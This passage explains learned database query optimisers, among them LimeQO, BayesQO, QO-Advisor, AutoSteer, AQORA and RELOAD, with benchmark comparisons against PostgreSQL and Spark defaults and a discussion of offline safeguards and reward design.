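Many databases run exactly the same queries repeatedly, for example to update a dashboard. Yi and colleagues cite studies of Amazon Redshift, a cloud database, in which more than half of all queries ran again within 24 hours and 80% within a month. Queries that took longer than an hour almost always ran again, so both s and N are likely to be large for them.

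Yi and colleagues' LimeQO tests alternative plans for such queries while the database is idle, or on a copy of it. It records the running times it measures in a table with a row for each query and a column for each set of hints. It predicts the missing times on the assumption that queries which respond similarly to some hints will respond similarly to others.

| | Default plan | Without nested loops |
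|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 4 s | 2 s |
| Query 2 | 40 s | not yet measured |

In the simplest version, each time is a number for the query multiplied by a number for the hints. Turning off nested loops halved the time for query 1, so the prediction for query 2 is 20 seconds. LimeQO uses several numbers for each query and each set of hints, which lets it represent several patterns at once. In matrix form,

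W ≈ QHᵀ

where W holds the running times, Q describes the queries and H describes the hints. LimeQO then measures the plan with the largest expected benefit, refits the numbers and repeats. In this example it would try query 2 without nested loops, because it expects to save 20 seconds.

On a workload that took three hours, an hour and a half of measurements cut the running time by half, so a single run of the faster workload saved as much time as the measurements had taken. Measuring every entry in the table would have taken more than ten days. LimeQO's neural network achieved the same gain in half an hour, but its predictions took 360 times as much computation.

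LimeQO's measurements make up for the time they take much sooner than Balsa's, for several reasons. LimeQO chooses among 48 plans per query in PostgreSQL, starts from PostgreSQL's own plan and stops each test once it reaches the best time so far. It also does not have to learn how to plan new queries. When one arrives, LimeQO runs it with the default plan and adds a row to the table. The workloads differ too, and LimeQO's may have had more room for improvement.

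Tao and colleagues' BayesQO spends more time on a single query and considers every join order instead of a fixed set of hints. A neural network turns each plan into a list of numbers, so similar plans have similar numbers. BayesQO fits a model to the measured running times, uses it to choose a promising list of numbers, and turns that list back into a plan to test. If it starts with the plans Bao's hints produce, its final choice is at least as good as the best of them.

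Tao and colleagues found plans that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those from earlier learned optimisers for some queries, and modestly faster plans for nearly all the others. Even a modest improvement can save more time than the search takes. If a query runs 300 times a day and an hour of searching cuts two seconds from each run, the time saved equals the search time after six days. The measurements can also help with later queries, because Tao and colleagues use them to train a language model that generates starting plans.

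### Safeguards in deployed systems

Companies that use learned optimisation mostly keep the search for better plans separate from users' queries. Tao and colleagues list Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba as examples. An offline component tests new plans and stores those that beat the ordinary planner's. When a query arrives, the database uses the stored plan if there is one and otherwise plans the query as usual, so no neural network has to run while the user waits.

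Microsoft's QO-Advisor works this way for SCOPE, the company's big-data processing system, where recurring jobs make up over 60% of the work. To limit the number of tests, it considers only plans produced by switching one planner rule on or off. AutoSteer, which Yi and colleagues also describe as a production system, tests a fixed number of the most promising plans. Both limits keep P small, but QO-Advisor can miss a fast plan that needs two rule changes.

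The offline check ensures that no stored plan is slower than the default, as long as the data stays similar. If the data changes, a stored plan can become slow, so BayesQO monitors the running times of its stored plans to determine when a query needs a new search. Each stored plan applies only to one exact query, so a query with a different filter goes to the ordinary planner.

He, Cui and colleagues (2025) show in *AQORA* how much can go wrong when an optimiser chooses poorly. They compared AutoSteer, Lero and their own system, AQORA, on Spark with data that put heavy pressure on memory. The table gives total time, including planning, relative to Spark's default settings. Queries that failed or reached the time limit count as 300 seconds. The extended JOB has 24 further queries over the film database, with different join structures.

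| | JOB | Extended JOB | Stack Exchange queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSteer | 5.3 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| Lero | 1.34 | 1.30 | 0.99 |
| AQORA | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

AutoSteer cut the total time by two-thirds on one set of queries but made it five times as long on another. It tended to turn off time-consuming planner rules, which led to very slow plans for complex queries. Running each plan offline and comparing it with the default would have caught these cases.

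Lero's plans ran about as fast as AQORA's, but choosing them took much longer. Lero had Spark generate more than ten candidate plans per query, at about ten seconds per plan. This planning time would recur on every run, so it reduces s. If planning takes longer than the better plan saves, no number of future runs can make up for it.

### AQORA: measuring while the query runs

AQORA gets its information from work that running the query requires anyway. Spark runs a query in stages, and the number of rows a stage produced is available when that stage ends. AQORA passes these counts to an agent, which can change the rest of the plan. The agent can swap two tables, move a table to the front of the join order, or have Spark copy a small table to every machine. It can also do nothing and wait for more information.

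In one example, Spark had just scanned a table and found that only one row passed the filter, but the plan used two larger tables first. The agent moved the one-row table to the front, which cut the data sent between machines by a factor of 18 and the running time by more than 45%.

An agent that received only the final running time would not know which of its changes had helped. AQORA therefore adds a small penalty after each change, based on how many extra shuffles it causes. A shuffle redistributes rows among the machines. If T is the total running time in seconds, the reward for the whole query is roughly

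−√T − (number of extra shuffles) / 10

and a failed query counts as 300 seconds. The square root keeps very slow queries from dominating the training.

The shuffle penalty can change which plan is best because, unlike the shaping bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, it does not cancel out at the end. A plan that takes 100 seconds without extra shuffles earns −10. One that takes 99 seconds with two extra shuffles earns −9.95 − 0.2 = −10.15, so the agent would learn to prefer the slower plan. The possible loss is small here, since the penalty for two shuffles is about the same as for four extra seconds on a query of this length.

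AQORA's decisions added less than a third of a second per query on average. None of its plans for the test queries failed or reached the time limit, though a few did during training. By default, AQORA allows at most three changes per query, a limit that He and colleagues chose by experiment. A higher limit would give the agent more feedback but would also require it to make good decisions in a wider range of situations.

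### RELOAD: fewer slowdowns on new queries

An offline check cannot protect a query the database has never run, so any safeguard has to come from the agent itself. Lee and colleagues built RELOAD, an addition to agents such as Balsa, to make those agents more reliable on individual queries without running more plans.

Balsa trains only on plans from the latest round, so it can forget what it learned from earlier ones. RELOAD keeps recent results and trains on some of them again. It chooses them at random, with a weight for each result:

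weight = 0.5 × prediction error + 0.5 × recency

Both quantities range from 0 to 1. The newest result has a weight of 0.5 if the network predicted it perfectly. A result from halfway back with the largest error has a weight of 0.75, so RELOAD is 1.5 times as likely to use it as the newest one. RELOAD also gives the network better starting parameters by first training it on groups of queries of similar complexity.

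Lee and colleagues tested the agents on 26 JOB queries whose structures did not appear in the training set. They ran PostgreSQL's plan for each query ten times to measure how much its running time normally varied, and ignored differences within that range. The table shows the number of queries on which each agent was slower than PostgreSQL throughout training, and the number on which it was faster at first but slower later.

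| | Slower throughout | Faster at first, then slower | Total out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| LOGER | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Balsa | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Balsa with RELOAD | 5 | 4 | 9 |

RELOAD reduced the number of queries that got worse during training from 12 to 4, as expected if Balsa had been forgetting useful results. It did not reduce the number on which Balsa never did well. Those queries may need plans that Balsa never tries, which retraining on old results cannot supply.

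RELOAD also shortened the time Balsa needed to match PostgreSQL on the test queries, from 5.3 to 4.7 hours on JOB. On TPC-DS, Balsa never matched PostgreSQL alone, but did so in 1.3 hours with RELOAD. By the end of training, its plans for the unseen JOB queries were 1.55 times as fast as PostgreSQL's in total, although about a third of the queries still counted as slowdowns. A company that wanted the faster total could use such an agent for new queries, then check any that recurred offline.
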